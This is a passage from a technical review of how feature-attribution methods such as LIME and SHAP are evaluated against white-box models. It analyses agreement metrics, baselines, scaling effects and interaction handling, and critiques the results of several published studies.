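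$$\mathrm{RBO}=(1-p)\sum_{\ell=1}^{M}p^{\ell-1}\,\frac{|T_\ell(r)\cap T_\ell(a)|}{\ell}+p^M.$$

The overlap at depth $\ell$ gets $p$ times the weight of the overlap at depth $\ell-1$. They set $p=1-1/M$, which favors the top of the ranking only mildly, because the last depth still gets more than a third of the weight of the first. If the ranking uses absolute scores, as theirs does, the measure ignores sign as well as magnitude.

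### Two attributions that divide the measures

Suppose the reference scores are (10, 1, 0.9, 0.8). Attribution A is (10, 0.8, 0.9, 1), and attribution B is (4, 3, 2, 1).

| Measure | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 0.9996 | 0.82 |
| Euclidean distance (lower is better) | 0.28 | 6.42 |
| Spearman correlation | 0.2 | 1 |
| Kendall's tau | 0 | 1 |
| Each of the four top-k measures, $k=2$ | 0.5 | 1 |
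| Rank-biased overlap, $p=0.75$ | 0.86 | 1 |

A scores better on both magnitude measures, and B scores better on all the rank measures. A gets the dominant feature exactly right and misses two minor ones by 0.2 each. B has the correct order but gives the dominant feature 4 units instead of 10. A is clearly the better description of how the model arrived at its output. B would be better only for someone who needs the order of all four features and doesn't care how far apart they are.

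Cosine similarity can also be misleading here, because an attribution of (10, 0, 0, 0) scores 0.99 even though it misses three of the four features.

Rahnama and colleagues give a similar example, in which the reference is (0.32, 0.2, 0.42) and the two attributions are (0.21, 0.1, 0.32) and (0.21, 0.3, 0.12). Their figures don't show a conflict, because the first attribution scores better on all three measures, although they write that the second does better on the Euclidean and cosine measures. The Spearman correlations are 1 for the first and −1 for the second, and the cosine similarities they give are 0.99 and 0.81. The values they label as Euclidean similarity, 0.179 and 0.28, are distances, so smaller is better. The second distance should be 0.335.

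### Signed or absolute scores

Taking absolute values before ranking puts the most influential features first, whether they raise or lower the output, but it hides sign errors. If the reference is (3, −2, 1), an attribution of (−3, 2, −1) gets a perfect Spearman correlation on absolute values although every sign is wrong. Ranking the signed values exposes this error, but it places strongly negative features below irrelevant ones, so the ranking no longer reflects importance. A sensible compromise is to rank by absolute value and measure sign agreement separately.

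Cosine similarity works best when the scores keep their signs. Removing the signs makes every product positive, which raises the cosine between unrelated lists. For two long lists of independent, normally distributed scores, the expected cosine is 0 with signs and about 0.64 without them.

Studies should state whether they used signed or absolute values for each measure. Rahnama and colleagues say they compared absolute values, yet they report an average cosine of −0.342 for local permutation importance on linear regression. Two lists of absolute values cannot have a negative cosine, so at least one list must have kept its signs. The reversed sign of local permutation importance would explain the negative result.

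### Ties at zero and unimportant features

A sparse model gives many features a reference score of exactly zero. Suppose three of ten features have nonzero scores, and an attribution ranks those three perfectly but gives each of the other seven a tiny nonzero score. With average ranks for the tied zeros, Spearman correlation is 0.81 and $\tau_b$ is 0.73, however the attribution orders the seven. If the software instead breaks ties by column order, Spearman correlation can be anywhere from 0.32 to 1, depending on how the columns are arranged.

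Pairwise rank agreement has a similar defect. Its formula records a 1 if the first feature of a pair is more important and a 0 otherwise, so a tie looks the same as a win for the second feature. Sign agreement also needs a rule for zeros. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) treats zero as a third sign, so a tiny positive score does not match an exact zero. Cosine similarity and Spearman correlation are undefined when all the scores in a list are zero, and dropping such cases without reporting it can make a method that often returns all zeros look better than it is.

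Small nonzero reference scores cause a bigger problem. Rahnama and colleagues prefer Spearman because it allows comparisons between methods with different scales, but they acknowledge that it will be low for every method if many features are unimportant, since their order will vary at random. The size of this effect is easy to calculate. If a method ranks all the important features correctly and puts the remaining $m$ in random order, its expected Spearman correlation is

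$$1-\frac{m(m^2-1)}{M(M^2-1)}.$$

Suppose an attribution method ranks the important features correctly and orders the unimportant ones at random. Its expected Spearman correlation with the model's built-in scores is 0.66 with ten features, three of them important, but only 0.27 with 50 features, five of them important, even though the method misorders only unimportant features.

### Findings from 2025 and 2026

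In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in language models. They removed one sentence at a time from a prompt and recorded the change in the log-odds of the answer "true" over "false". Results from two runs on OpenAI's GPT-4o had a Pearson correlation of 0.953 but a Spearman correlation of 0.869. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues attribute the gap to the many sentences with almost no effect, whose order changed between runs.

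Their experiments also show that a few bad extreme scores can distort a magnitude measure as much as many near-zero scores distort a rank measure. For some prompts, the model's interface did not return a probability for one of the two answers. When they filled these gaps with an extreme value, 15% of the scores for GPT-4.1 accounted for 81% of the variance. Across pairs of models available only through such interfaces, the median squared Pearson correlation fell from 0.521 to 0.133.

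Hwang and colleagues found a case where the rank changes also affected important features. They reran SHAP with different background samples on the same models and inputs, then counted how often two runs differed by more than a randomised baseline. On a credit dataset with ten features and a neural network called FT-Transformer, Euclidean distance exceeded its baseline in about 0% of comparisons, while a measure of overlap between the top three features did so in 49%. The top feature changed in 42.9% of comparisons. They suggest the top scores were close together, so small changes could reorder them.

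The 0% is only partly reassuring, because the baseline for distance may have been too lenient. It came from randomly dividing a fixed total of 0.4 among the features, without matching the total to each input. The overlap measure is coarse and can exaggerate disagreement, since just swapping the third and fourth features moves its distance from 0 to 0.5. The changes in the leading feature are stronger evidence because they don't depend on either baseline.

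In *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025) give a different reason for using Spearman correlation. They argue that it is more reliable than cosine similarity because it separates good explanations from bad ones more clearly. They compared attributions for a language model's answer with attributions for five explanations the model then generated for that answer. On one question-answering dataset with LIME, the average Spearman correlation was 0.05 for the worst of the five explanations and 0.32 for the best. The corresponding cosine similarities were 0.077 and 0.087.

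A wide spread of scores does not show that a measure is reliable, because noise also spreads scores out. Five random rankings of about 75 words would on average produce a gap of 0.27 between the best and worst scores, the same as the observed gap. Testing the measure on explanations already known to be good or bad would give better evidence. A white box check can do something equivalent by adding known errors to the reference scores and testing which measure detects them.

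These findings suggest checking where the rank changes occur before interpreting a low rank correlation. Changes among near-zero scores are mostly noise, but changes among large scores that are close together matter to anyone who reads only the top of the list. Neither kind necessarily means that the estimated contributions are far off.

### Agreement by chance

The measures have very different chance levels. For a random ranking of $M$ features, the expected values are 0 for Spearman and Kendall's tau, 0.5 for pairwise rank agreement, $k/M$ for top-$k$ feature agreement and $1/M$ for rank agreement. In one experiment, Krishna and colleagues used the top five of seven features, for which chance alone gives a feature agreement of 0.71 and a rank agreement of only 0.14. Feature agreement cannot fall below 0.6 in this case, because two sets of five out of seven must share at least three members.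 Krishna and colleagues observed that methods scored higher on feature agreement and pairwise rank agreement than on the other measures, which is the pattern chance would produce.

Rank-biased overlap is also high by chance. In the version that Hwang and colleagues use, a random ranking of four features scores 0.68 on average and a completely reversed ranking scores 0.52. The 0.86 for attribution A in the table is therefore weaker evidence of agreement than it looks.

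Spearman's coefficient varies more by chance when there are fewer features. With three features and no ties, it can only be 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1. A random ranking reaches 0.7 or more one time in six with three features, about 12% of the time with five, and about 1% with ten. Averaging over many test inputs reduces this problem but does not make the averages comparable between datasets with different numbers of features. Swapping the two least important features in an otherwise perfect ranking lowers the coefficient by 0.5 with three features and by 0.012 with ten. The datasets that Rahnama and colleagues used have between 3 and 58 features.

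A random ranking is also too weak a baseline. If the same feature dominates a model's output for nearly every input, an attribution that never changes will score well. A stricter baseline compares each attribution with the reference scores for a different input. Chlenski and colleagues ran a version of this test between language models. Shuffling one model's scores freely reduced the median squared correlation from 0.451 to zero. When they shuffled only among sentences with the same role and position in the prompt, the same correct answer and the same answers from both models, the median was 0.175. More than a third of the apparent agreement could therefore be obtained without knowing what the sentence said.

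### Whether 0.7 is a meaningful pass mark

Rahnama and colleagues expect an accurate method to have an average Spearman correlation above 0.7, and not below 0.5, and cite a 2017 work by Ross for these figures. Such cut-offs are rules of thumb for describing how strongly two variables are related. Meeting them is weak evidence that a method has recovered a known answer, for which the natural target is 1. They also stay the same regardless of how many features there are or how many of them matter. The method that ranked five important features out of 50 perfectly would fail with 0.27, and attribution B would pass with 1.

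*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) uses the same two cut-offs, but to decide whether attributions for several models agree on one input. It calls its score a heuristic with no formal statistical guarantees, but tests the cut-offs on a fifth model that was not used to compute the score. Attributions for inputs scoring above 0.7 had an 89.2% chance of agreeing with the fifth model's, compared with 34.1% for inputs scoring below 0.5, which was barely better than random overlap. This result supports the 0.7 cut-off only for that score and those models.

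For a white box check, a better standard is the score exact SHAP values would get on the same measure. In the earlier three-feature example, that ceiling was a Spearman correlation of only 0.5. If a randomised method scores below the ceiling, repeating it on the same inputs shows how much of the gap is sampling noise.

### What averages hide

An average correlation of zero can mean that a method is useless on every input, or that it is right on half of them and exactly backwards on the rest. Rahnama and colleagues point out that some of their low averages come from large variation within a dataset. However, they also read an average of 0.075 as showing that the best method could not find the correct ranking for even 10% of inputs. The average doesn't support that conclusion, because it would be about the same if 40% of the rankings were perfect and the others averaged −0.54.

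*On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) may offer an example of this problem. Schoenegger and Roth studied methods that score training documents, rather than input features, by their influence on a language model's output. Some pairs of methods had almost no rank correlation on average, yet one method's scores predicted well which of two documents the other method would rank higher. These results seem incompatible, because the share of document pairs that two methods put in the same order on a single test case is a rescaled Kendall's tau. But they made the predictions with a separate regression for each test case, and its weight could be negative. A reversed ranking therefore counted as predictable, and positive and negative correlations could have cancelled out in the average.

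When the scores from all inputs are pooled into one correlation, inputs with large scores dominate it. Chlenski and colleagues checked for this by subtracting each prompt's mean, which changed none of their median squared correlations by more than 0.05. The effect could be larger in other data.

### What to report together

No single measure covers size, order and direction, so a study needs at least one magnitude measure and one rank measure. Signed cosine similarity and relative Euclidean error work well together for magnitude because only the error depends on overall scale. If the cosine is high but the relative error is large, the attribution probably has the right proportions but the wrong scale.

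To compare feature order, *MCIR* (2026) reports $\tau_b$ for the full ranking and the overlap between the top $k$ features. A low $\tau_b$ with a high overlap suggests that the rankings differ among the minor features. Sign agreement on the same top features measures whether the two sets of scores agree on the direction of each feature's effect. Reporting results for several values of $k$ shows whether they depend on the cut-off.

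*AGOP-IxG* (2026) adds a measure that suits sparse models, the share of the total absolute attribution that goes to features whose true score is zero:

$$\frac{\sum_{j:\,r_j=0}|a_j|}{\sum_j |a_j|}.$$

This measure avoids the problem of ties because the order of the unused features does not affect it. In a white box check, a feature should count as unused only if the model never uses it, since a feature with a nonzero weight can contribute zero for one input because its value is zero. *AGOP-IxG* evaluates only correctly classified inputs because its true scores come from the data, not the model. White box checks don't need this restriction.

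Reports should include each result's spread across inputs, the score from mismatched inputs and the score of an error-free run. They should also include the number of features and the rules for handling signs, ties and undefined cases, because any of these can change a rank correlation by more than the difference between two methods.

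## Experiments on linear, logistic and naive Bayes models

Rahnama and colleagues ran the white box check on 40 tabular datasets. LIME and SHAP matched the built-in scores of linear regressions well, but matched those of logistic regression and naive Bayes poorly. The difference is surprising, because on the log-odds scale a logistic regression is a weighted sum just like a linear regression, and a post-hoc method that uses only inputs and outputs cannot distinguish the two. The paper's tables and an earlier version of the study suggest that much of the gap comes from data preparation and baselines rather than the type of model.

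### How the study worked

Rahnama and colleagues (online 2023, print 2024) call their reference scores model-intrinsic additive scores (MIAS). These are the contributions defined earlier for each type of model, so they differ between inputs.

Half of the datasets are regression problems with 3 to 15 features, and the researchers trained a linear regression on each. The other half are classification problems with 3 to 58 features, and the researchers trained both a logistic regression and a Gaussian naive Bayes classifier on each. They standardised the numerical features and gave every category its own column of ones and zeros.

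LIME and KernelSHAP each used 5,000 perturbed samples per input. Local permutation importance used as many replacement values as there were training rows. For the classifiers, all three methods explained the log-odds of the predicted class. For each test input, the researchers computed the Spearman correlation between the absolute scores, then averaged the correlations over the test set to get one figure per dataset.

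The table shows the mean of those figures over 20 datasets, with the standard deviation between datasets in brackets.

| Model | LIME | SHAP | Permutation importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.885 (0.059) | 0.920 (0.041) | 0.677 (0.306) |
| Logistic regression | 0.258 (0.409) | 0.212 (0.363) | 0.237 (0.369) |
| Naive Bayes | 0.137 (0.435) | 0.228 (0.298) | 0.115 (0.465) |

LIME and SHAP passed the researchers' threshold of 0.7 on every regression dataset. Rahnama and colleagues conclude that both methods pass the sanity check for linear regression but should not be trusted in high-stakes classification in their current state. Rahnama's (2025) doctoral thesis, *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Local Feature Attribution Explanations*, repeats the contrast between linear regression and the two classifiers.

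The results do not show which method is best on the classifiers. The researchers ran a Friedman test, which ranks the methods within each dataset and checks whether the average ranks differ by more than chance. For linear regression the p-value was 0.032, and a follow-up test found a significant difference only between SHAP and permutation importance. For both classifiers the paper reports a p-value of about 0.83 and the same test statistic, 0.363. The repeated statistic may be a copying error, but redoing the test from the published averages gives p-values of about 0.95 for logistic regression and 0.14 for naive Bayes, which are still not significant.

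### Problems in the linear regression results

With standardised features, SHAP and permutation importance should have the same baseline as the reference scores and score close to 1 on every linear regression. SHAP's score of 0.920 is a little low. Permutation importance is erratic, scoring above 0.95 on seven datasets and no higher than 0.86 on the other 13, with a low of −0.105 on an earthquake dataset.

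Six of the seven high scores come from simulated robot arms and one from stock-market returns, and in all of these the raw features average about zero. Permutation importance would produce this pattern if it took its replacement values from uncentred data, since that mistake would do no harm where the raw means were already near zero. This explanation is an inference from the scores, and the paper doesn't discuss it. If it is right, the low average for permutation importance doesn't support Rahnama and colleagues' conclusion that additive methods have an advantage on linear regression.

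The cosine similarities are even stranger. On linear regression, SHAP has an average cosine of 0.075 despite a Spearman correlation of 0.920, and LIME has an average cosine of 0.050. Like the negative cosine for permutation importance, these figures are hard to reconcile with the statement that the study compared absolute values, which Rahnama repeats in a blog post. If two lists of absolute values rank $M$ features in the same order, their cosine is at least $1/\sqrt{M}$, or 0.35 for the half of the regression datasets that have eight features.

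Removing the signs from only one list would produce this combination of a high Spearman correlation and a low cosine. If the reference is (4, −3, −2, 1) and the attribution is (4, 3, 2, 1), the Spearman correlation on absolute values is 1 and the cosine is 0.13. The published cosines therefore probably reflect how the code handled signs and are weak evidence about the attributions' accuracy.

The table with these cosines also gives average Spearman correlations of 0.904 for LIME and 0.507 for permutation importance, where the table above has 0.885 and 0.677. Both tables give 0.920 for SHAP. The figures in the table above are safer to use because they match the averages of the individual dataset results. The others may be left over from an earlier run.

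### Datasets with categorical features

The classifiers' average scores are low, but the scores differ sharply between datasets. On logistic regression, LIME scored 0.918 on Banknote, 0.832 on Iris and 0.841 on Pima Indians, which have between four and eight numerical features and no categorical ones. It scored −0.086 on Adult, a census dataset with eight categorical features, and 0.095 on HR, which has ten.

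Rahnama and colleagues partly credit the high scores to the datasets having few numerical features and no categorical ones. The lack of categorical features seems to matter more, because LIME and SHAP still scored 0.882 and 0.871 on Breast Cancer, which has 30 numerical features. The researchers also overstate the results on the easy datasets when they write that every average for Banknote, Iris and Pima Indians is above 0.7 for both classifiers. On Pima Indians, permutation importance scored only 0.593 with logistic regression, and SHAP scored 0.541 with naive Bayes.

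A few categorical features seem to lower scores as much as many do. Audit has 23 numerical features and only three categorical ones, yet no method scored above 0.075 on it. Among the 14 datasets with categorical features, no method reached 0.5 on either classifier. In a synthetic experiment, however, the researchers started with 40 numerical features and converted more and more of them to categorical ones, and the scores of LIME and SHAP on logistic regression fell only slightly.

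Category columns do cause a baseline mismatch, which lowers the scores. But the 2021 preprint of the study, *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models*, suggests that this is not the whole explanation. The same four researchers used the same 20 classification datasets and got much higher averages. On logistic regression they were 0.497 for LIME, 0.396 for SHAP and 0.550 for permutation importance, and on naive Bayes they were 0.552, 0.401 and 0.629. Averaging the two groups of datasets separately shows where the scores changed on logistic regression:

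| Method | Six numerical datasets, 2021 | Same six, 2023 | Fourteen datasets with categories, 2021 | Same fourteen, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.745 | 0.837 | 0.391 | 0.009 |
| SHAP | 0.667 | 0.682 | 0.281 | 0.011 |
| Permutation importance | 0.714 | 0.714 | 0.480 | 0.033 |

For both classifiers, permutation importance has the same score to three decimal places in both versions on each of the six numerical datasets, so its calculation apparently didn't change for numerical features. The entire drop came from the 14 datasets with categorical features, where its average score on naive Bayes fell from 0.607 to −0.127.

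The naive Bayes models also changed, with test accuracy falling from 0.953 to 0.07 on Insurance and from 0.749 to 0.38 on HR but staying the same on the numerical datasets. Reversing the predictions of a two-class model with 7% accuracy would give 93% accuracy, so ordinary bad luck in training is unlikely to explain the Insurance result.

The most likely reason is that the researchers changed how their code handled categorical features between the two versions. For example, if the columns were in a different order in the reference and the attribution, the average correlations would be around zero. This is also an inference. The guide to the published code, *Can Local Additive Explanations Explain Linear Additive Models?*, lists the scripts for each step but doesn't explain the change. The paper describes one difference in method: in two-class problems, the preprint explained class 1, while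 the later version explained the predicted class. Switching between two classes only reverses the signs of the log-odds scores, so it cannot affect a correlation of absolute values.

Rahnama and colleagues offer other explanations for the poor results on classifiers. One is that LIME and SHAP fit linear regressions to predicted probabilities, but in this study they fit log-odds. Another is that logistic regression and naive Bayes have more complex decision boundaries than linear regression. That may be true of naive Bayes, but the boundary of a logistic regression is a straight line or a plane.

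They also attribute the low scores on HR and Titanic to poor predictive performance, since logistic regression was only 78% and 79% accurate there. But LIME scored 0.695 on Haberman, where logistic regression had its lowest accuracy in the study, 66%. There is also no obvious reason why accuracy should matter, because the reference scores describe what the model computes and are correct however badly it predicts.

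### Scaling and the Spambase exception

Spambase, a set of emails labelled as spam or not, doesn't fit the split between numerical and categorical datasets. It has 58 numerical features by the researchers' count and no categorical ones. On logistic regression, LIME scored 0.856, but SHAP scored only 0.223 and permutation importance 0.552. On naive Bayes, LIME scored −0.389, SHAP 0.179 and permutation importance 0.463.

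An experiment on scaling in the 2021 preprint probably explains SHAP's low score. The researchers repeated the check with three ways of preparing numerical features. Standard scaling subtracts the mean, robust scaling subtracts the median, and min-max scaling subtracts the minimum. Each also divides by a measure of spread. The models' test accuracy barely changed, but the agreement scores for logistic regression changed a great deal. These are the averages over the six numerical datasets:

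| Scaling | Value that becomes zero | LIME | SHAP | Permutation importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Mean | 0.745 | 0.667 | 0.714 |
| Robust | Median | 0.544 | 0.925 | 0.461 |
| Min-max | Minimum | 0.260 | 0.551 | 0.195 |

LIME and permutation importance agree best with the reference when the features are centred on the mean, which is roughly the baseline both methods use. SHAP agrees best when they are centred on the median. This suggests the researchers used the training median, or a point near it, as KernelSHAP's background, a common shortcut. If they did, standardising the features did not remove the baseline mismatch for SHAP.

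The mismatch is worst for skewed features, whose mean and median are far apart. Most of Spambase's features are word frequencies, which are zero in most emails and high in a few. SHAP's score on Spambase rose from 0.244 with standard scaling to 0.967 with robust scaling. It rose from 0.377 to 0.961 on Haberman, where the number of cancerous lymph nodes in surgical patients is also skewed. SHAP can evidently recover the terms of a logistic regression with dozens of features if the baselines match.

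Scaling barely changed the results for naive Bayes, by contrast. Over the same six datasets, SHAP's average stayed between 0.506 and 0.509 under all three kinds of scaling, and permutation importance's average stayed between 0.680 and 0.683. The preprint leaves open why scaling affects only one of the two models. The likely reason is that rescaling doesn't change the likelihood ratios of naive Bayes.

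The one large exception was LIME on Spambase with naive Bayes, which scored −0.259 with standard scaling and about 0.79 with the other two scaling methods. Scaling should not change the reference scores or LIME's attributions here, so the negative score probably comes from a numerical problem.

These results also weaken the preprint's argument that the reference is the only decomposition the model uses, since recentring the features changes it.

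The later version of the study shows the same pattern, though it is weaker because the 14 datasets with categorical features dominate the average. Rahnama and colleagues found that, on logistic regression, switching from standard to robust scaling raised SHAP's average over all 20 datasets from 0.212 to 0.298. The same switch lowered LIME's average from 0.258 to 0.192 and permutation importance's from 0.237 to 0.176. A researcher could therefore name either LIME or SHAP as the best method for logistic regression, depending on the scaling.

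### Sample size, correlated features and variation between inputs

The number of perturbed samples made no difference to SHAP on linear regression, as theory predicts. LIME improved with more samples on three of the regression datasets that Rahnama and colleagues tested. On the classifiers, scores rose up to 5,000 samples and then dropped sharply at 7,000 on the Donors and Loan datasets. The researchers chose 5,000 for the main experiment because it gave the highest average agreement, a choice that slightly favours LIME and SHAP.

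They suggest that more samples may widen the neighbourhood around an input, making a local explanation more like a global one. That is unlikely to be the cause here, because KernelSHAP has no neighbourhood to widen, and on an additive model the width of LIME's neighbourhood makes little or no difference to its explanation. Donors and Loan both have categorical features, so the drop may be related to the other unexplained results on such datasets.

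Rahnama and colleagues found that, on the classifiers, LIME and SHAP scored higher for datasets with more pairs of features correlated above 0.75, although researchers had previously warned that correlated features make attributions less accurate. They point out that their models have no interaction terms, and on such models correlation should make no difference to KernelSHAP. The positive trend may be a side effect of the split between datasets with and without categorical features. Breast Cancer, for instance, has many closely related measurements of cell size and no categorical features.

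The scores also varied widely between inputs. For LIME on Adult with logistic regression, correlations ranged from -1 to 1. Permutation importance also varied widely on some of the linear regressions. Rahnama and colleagues argue that LIME and SHAP need a way of withholding explanations that are unlikely to be accurate. The spread alone doesn't establish this, because a baseline mismatch also affects some inputs much more than others. The mismatch can reverse the feature ranking for an input whose values are close to both baselines, but it barely changes the ranking for one whose values are far from them.

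### OpenXAI and coefficients as the reference

Agarwal, Ley and colleagues (2022), in *OpenXAI*, also checked attributions against logistic regressions, but they used the models' coefficients as the reference instead of their contributions. OpenXAI is a public benchmark that provides a trained logistic regression and a trained neural network for each of seven real datasets and one synthetic one. The researchers tested six attribution methods and a random baseline on the first 1,000 test inputs of each dataset. They compared attributions with coefficients only for the logistic regressions.

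Four of the six methods, including SmoothGrad, use the model's gradient, which measures how fast the output changes as each feature changes. Of the other three, vanilla gradient takes the gradient at the input, integrated gradients averages it along a path from a baseline to the input, and Gradient × Input multiplies each feature's gradient by the feature's value. The table gives each method's average Spearman correlation with the coefficients on Adult and on HELOC, a dataset of home equity loan applications.

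| Method | HELOC | Adult |
|---|---|---|
| Vanilla gradient | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| LIME | 0.946 | 0.876 |
| SHAP | 0.291 | 0.319 |
| Gradient × Input | 0.291 | 0.215 |
| Random scores | 0.002 | 0.003 |

The perfect scores follow from the choice of reference, as they did for SmoothGrad. Integrated gradients normally multiplies the averaged gradient by the distance from the baseline, which would turn it into a contribution, but OpenXAI's settings switch this multiplication off. LIME similarly does well because the benchmark runs it in its numerical mode, which returns rescaled coefficients.

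Gradient × Input multiplies each coefficient of a logistic regression by the feature's value, which gives each feature's exact contribution to the log-odds. If it explains the probability instead, every score changes by the same factor and the ranking stays the same. OpenXAI therefore gives correlations of only 0.291 on HELOC and 0.215 on Adult to scores that a study using MIAS would treat as correct. SHAP scores low for the same reason, since the benchmark runs it with a baseline of zero, where it estimates nearly the same quantity as Gradient × Input.

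Rahnama and colleagues object that coefficients are a global explanation, a single list for the whole dataset, and so cannot be used to grade explanations of individual predictions. They give the example of a logistic regression with two features whose coefficients are both 0.422. For the input (1, 0), only the first feature adds anything to the log-odds, but judged by their coefficients, the two are equally important.

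The objection is right about SHAP, but a list of coefficients that is the same for every input can still be correct for an individual input. In a logistic regression, increasing a feature by one unit changes the log-odds by the same amount everywhere. Coefficients are therefore the correct reference for methods that estimate this sensitivity, while methods that estimate how much each feature added to the output should be compared with contributions. OpenXAI uses the same reference for both kinds of method, so its ranking mostly reflects whether a method reports sensitivities or contributions.

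Agarwal and colleagues are similarly concerned that other benchmarks' synthetic datasets don't guarantee that an accurate model relies on the intended features. Their own dataset has independent features and well-separated clusters of points, and each cluster has its own feature weights. They argue that any accurate model must follow those weights. A logistic regression can't, because it has only one weight per feature for all the clusters.

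The table's figures come from a revised version of the OpenXAI paper, in which the three gradient methods still get perfect scores. Agarwal and colleagues present the results to illustrate how the benchmark can reveal the limitations of existing explanation methods. SHAP's low score on logistic regression, however, reflects a difference in definition.

The choice of reference can reverse the verdict on a method. On Adult with logistic regression, LIME's average Spearman correlation was 0.876 in OpenXAI, 0.270 in the 2021 preprint and −0.086 in the version Rahnama and colleagues published in 2023. The studies also differed in their LIME settings and data preparation, so the three numbers are not directly comparable.

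## Experiments on generalized additive models and models with interactions

Linear regression, logistic regression and naive Bayes have one term per feature, so every reference score has an obvious counterpart in the attribution. Many GAMs also have interaction terms, but LIME and SHAP return one score per feature, so a researcher has to decide how to compare an interaction term's score with the scores of its individual features.

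### Why joint terms are hard to grade

Suppose the model is $f(x)=x_1x_2$, the input is $(3,5)$, and the features are independent with means of 1 and 2. The model's only term contributes 15 and its average output is 2, so SHAP divides the difference of 13 between the two features. Revealing $x_1$ first raises the expected output from 2 to 6, and revealing it second raises the output from 5 to 15. SHAP averages these increases of 4 and 10 to give $x_1$ an attribution of 7, which leaves 6 for $x_2$. The model has no separate term for either feature, so neither attribution can be checked individually against a built-in score.

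The model's own terms are not unique either. The same function can take the form

$$f(x)=2+2(x_1-1)+(x_2-2)+(x_1-1)(x_2-2),$$

in which the contributions are 4 for $x_1$, 3 for $x_2$ and 6 for the pair. *Considerations When Learning Additive Explanations for Black-Box Models* (2018) makes the general point that no single additive explanation can perfectly describe a model with non-additive parts.

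This matters for explainable boosting machines (EBMs), which are GAMs that build their curves from small boosted decision trees. EBM software fits the single-feature curves first, then selects pairs of features that interact and refits the model with those pairs included. Krúpová, Rachdi and Guibert (2025) warn in *Explainable Boosting Machine for Predicting Claim Severity and Frequency in Car Insurance* that adding interaction terms can change a feature's own contribution.

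One way around the problem is to compute scores for pairs as well. Bordt and von Luxburg introduced n-Shapley values, which score every group of up to $n$ features. With $n=1$ they are ordinary SHAP values, and with $n=2$ they are 4, 3 and 6 in the example. Krúpová and colleagues cite this work to argue that second-order Shapley values recover the pair terms of an EBM. They do so exactly only if the model's terms are in the matching form, since the pair's built-in score would be 15 instead of 6 if the model stored the whole product as one term. The computation required also grows quickly with the order of the interactions.

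### How MatchEffects compares groups of features

Carmichael and Scheirer keep the single-feature scores and compare totals over groups of features, using an algorithm called MatchEffects. For example, the terms of the model $f(x)=x_1+x_1x_2+4x_3$ contribute 3, 15 and 8 at the input $(3,5,2)$. With the same means as before and a mean of 0 for $x_3$, the exact SHAP values are 9, 6 and 8.

1. Link a model term to an attribution score whenever they share a feature. The term $x_1$ links to the score for $x_1$, the term $x_1x_2$ links to the scores for $x_1$ and $x_2$, and the term $4x_3$ links to the score for $x_3$.
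2. Find the connected groups. Here $x_1$ and $x_2$ form one group and $x_3$ forms another.
3. Add up each side within each group. The model's totals are 18 and 8, and SHAP's are 15 and 8.
4. Correct SHAP's baseline by adding the mean contributions of the terms in each group. These are 1 and 2 for the first group and 0 for the second, so SHAP's totals become 18 and 8, a perfect match.

If a method returns interaction scores for exactly the same sets of features as the model's terms, the algorithm compares the scores one by one instead of adding them up.

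Comparing totals misses errors within a group that cancel out. An attribution of $(-85,100,8)$ would also pass, because its first two scores add up to 15. If every feature in a model belongs to the same group, a method can pass just by producing scores that add up to the output.

Carmichael and Scheirer therefore report an overlap score alongside the errors. For each link, they divide the number of features that the term and the score share by the number that appear in either, then average the results within each group and then across groups. In the example, the links in the first group have overlaps of 1, 0.5 and 0.5, which average 0.67, and the second group has an overlap of 1, so the overall score is 0.83. A model whose single term uses all 20 features would score only 0.05. The overlap score measures how detailed the comparison is. It doesn't measure the accuracy of the attribution, because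 it depends on which features appear together and not on the size of any contribution.

Exact SHAP values always pass this test. The SHAP values of a sum are the sums of the SHAP values of its terms, a term gives nothing to features it does not use, and its shares add up to its value minus its average. For any group $G$, therefore,

$$\sum_{i\in G}\phi_i=\sum_{j:\,D_j\subseteq G}\Bigl(f_j(x_{D_j})-E\bigl[f_j(X_{D_j})\bigr]\Bigr),$$

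where $D_j$ is the set of features in term $j$ and the averages are over the background data. Adding the averages back gives the reference total, however complicated the interactions are. When KernelSHAP fails the test, the cause must be estimation error, a mismatch in the background data or a fault in the code. The test cannot tell a researcher whether SHAP divides an interaction sensibly between its features.

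### Two thousand synthetic models

Carmichael and Scheirer generated 2,000 random formulas with 2 to 1,024 features, some of which did not appear in the formula. They drew each feature's values independently and uniformly between −1 and 1, and discarded 16 formulas that did not produce real numbers. The interactions involved two or three features.

The experiments tested LIME, KernelSHAP, partial dependence plots (PDPs), MAPLE and SHAPR. PDPs show how the model's average output changes as one feature varies. MAPLE fits a local linear model and uses a random forest to decide which data points count as close to the input. SHAPR estimates conditional Shapley values.

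Errors grew for all five methods with more features, more interactions and more features per interaction. SHAP had the smallest errors. LIME did better than MAPLE on one of the two distance measures (cosine and Euclidean) and worse on the other.

Each method's average covers only the models it could explain, which were 91% of the total for SHAP, 82% for PDP, 80% for MAPLE, 40% for SHAPR and 39% for LIME. MAPLE and SHAPR often ran out of time or memory. LIME typically failed because perturbed copies of the input were invalid, for example when a formula took the logarithm of a negative number. LIME's error appeared to fall as features were added only because the large models it could explain were simple. Its average therefore makes it look more accurate than it is, and SHAP's true lead is probably larger than the published one. A fairer comparison would use only the models that every method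 could explain.

SHAP's error most likely grows with interactions because KernelSHAP samples sets of features. Interactions leave a residual in its regression, so the scores depend on which sets it draws. With hundreds of features, it can draw only a tiny fraction of the possible sets.

Carmichael and Scheirer illustrate one interaction in detail, the formula $x_1+e^{x_4}+\log(x_1x_4)+x_4/x_1$. Its terms all share features, so they form a single group whose total is the whole output. KernelSHAP forces its scores to add up to the output minus the baseline, even when it samples, so the totals should match at every input. They instead report an average cosine distance of 0.492 and an error that grows rapidly as one feature approaches zero. A wrong baseline can't explain that growth, because it would shift the total by the same amount everywhere. The cause is more likely to be numerical or in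 the code, so the example is not good evidence that SHAP mishandles interactions.

SHAPR did much worse than SHAP on interactions, which surprised Carmichael and Scheirer. Because the synthetic features were independent, the two methods have the same correct answer, so SHAPR's extra error must come from estimation.

### GAMs and additive neural networks on real data

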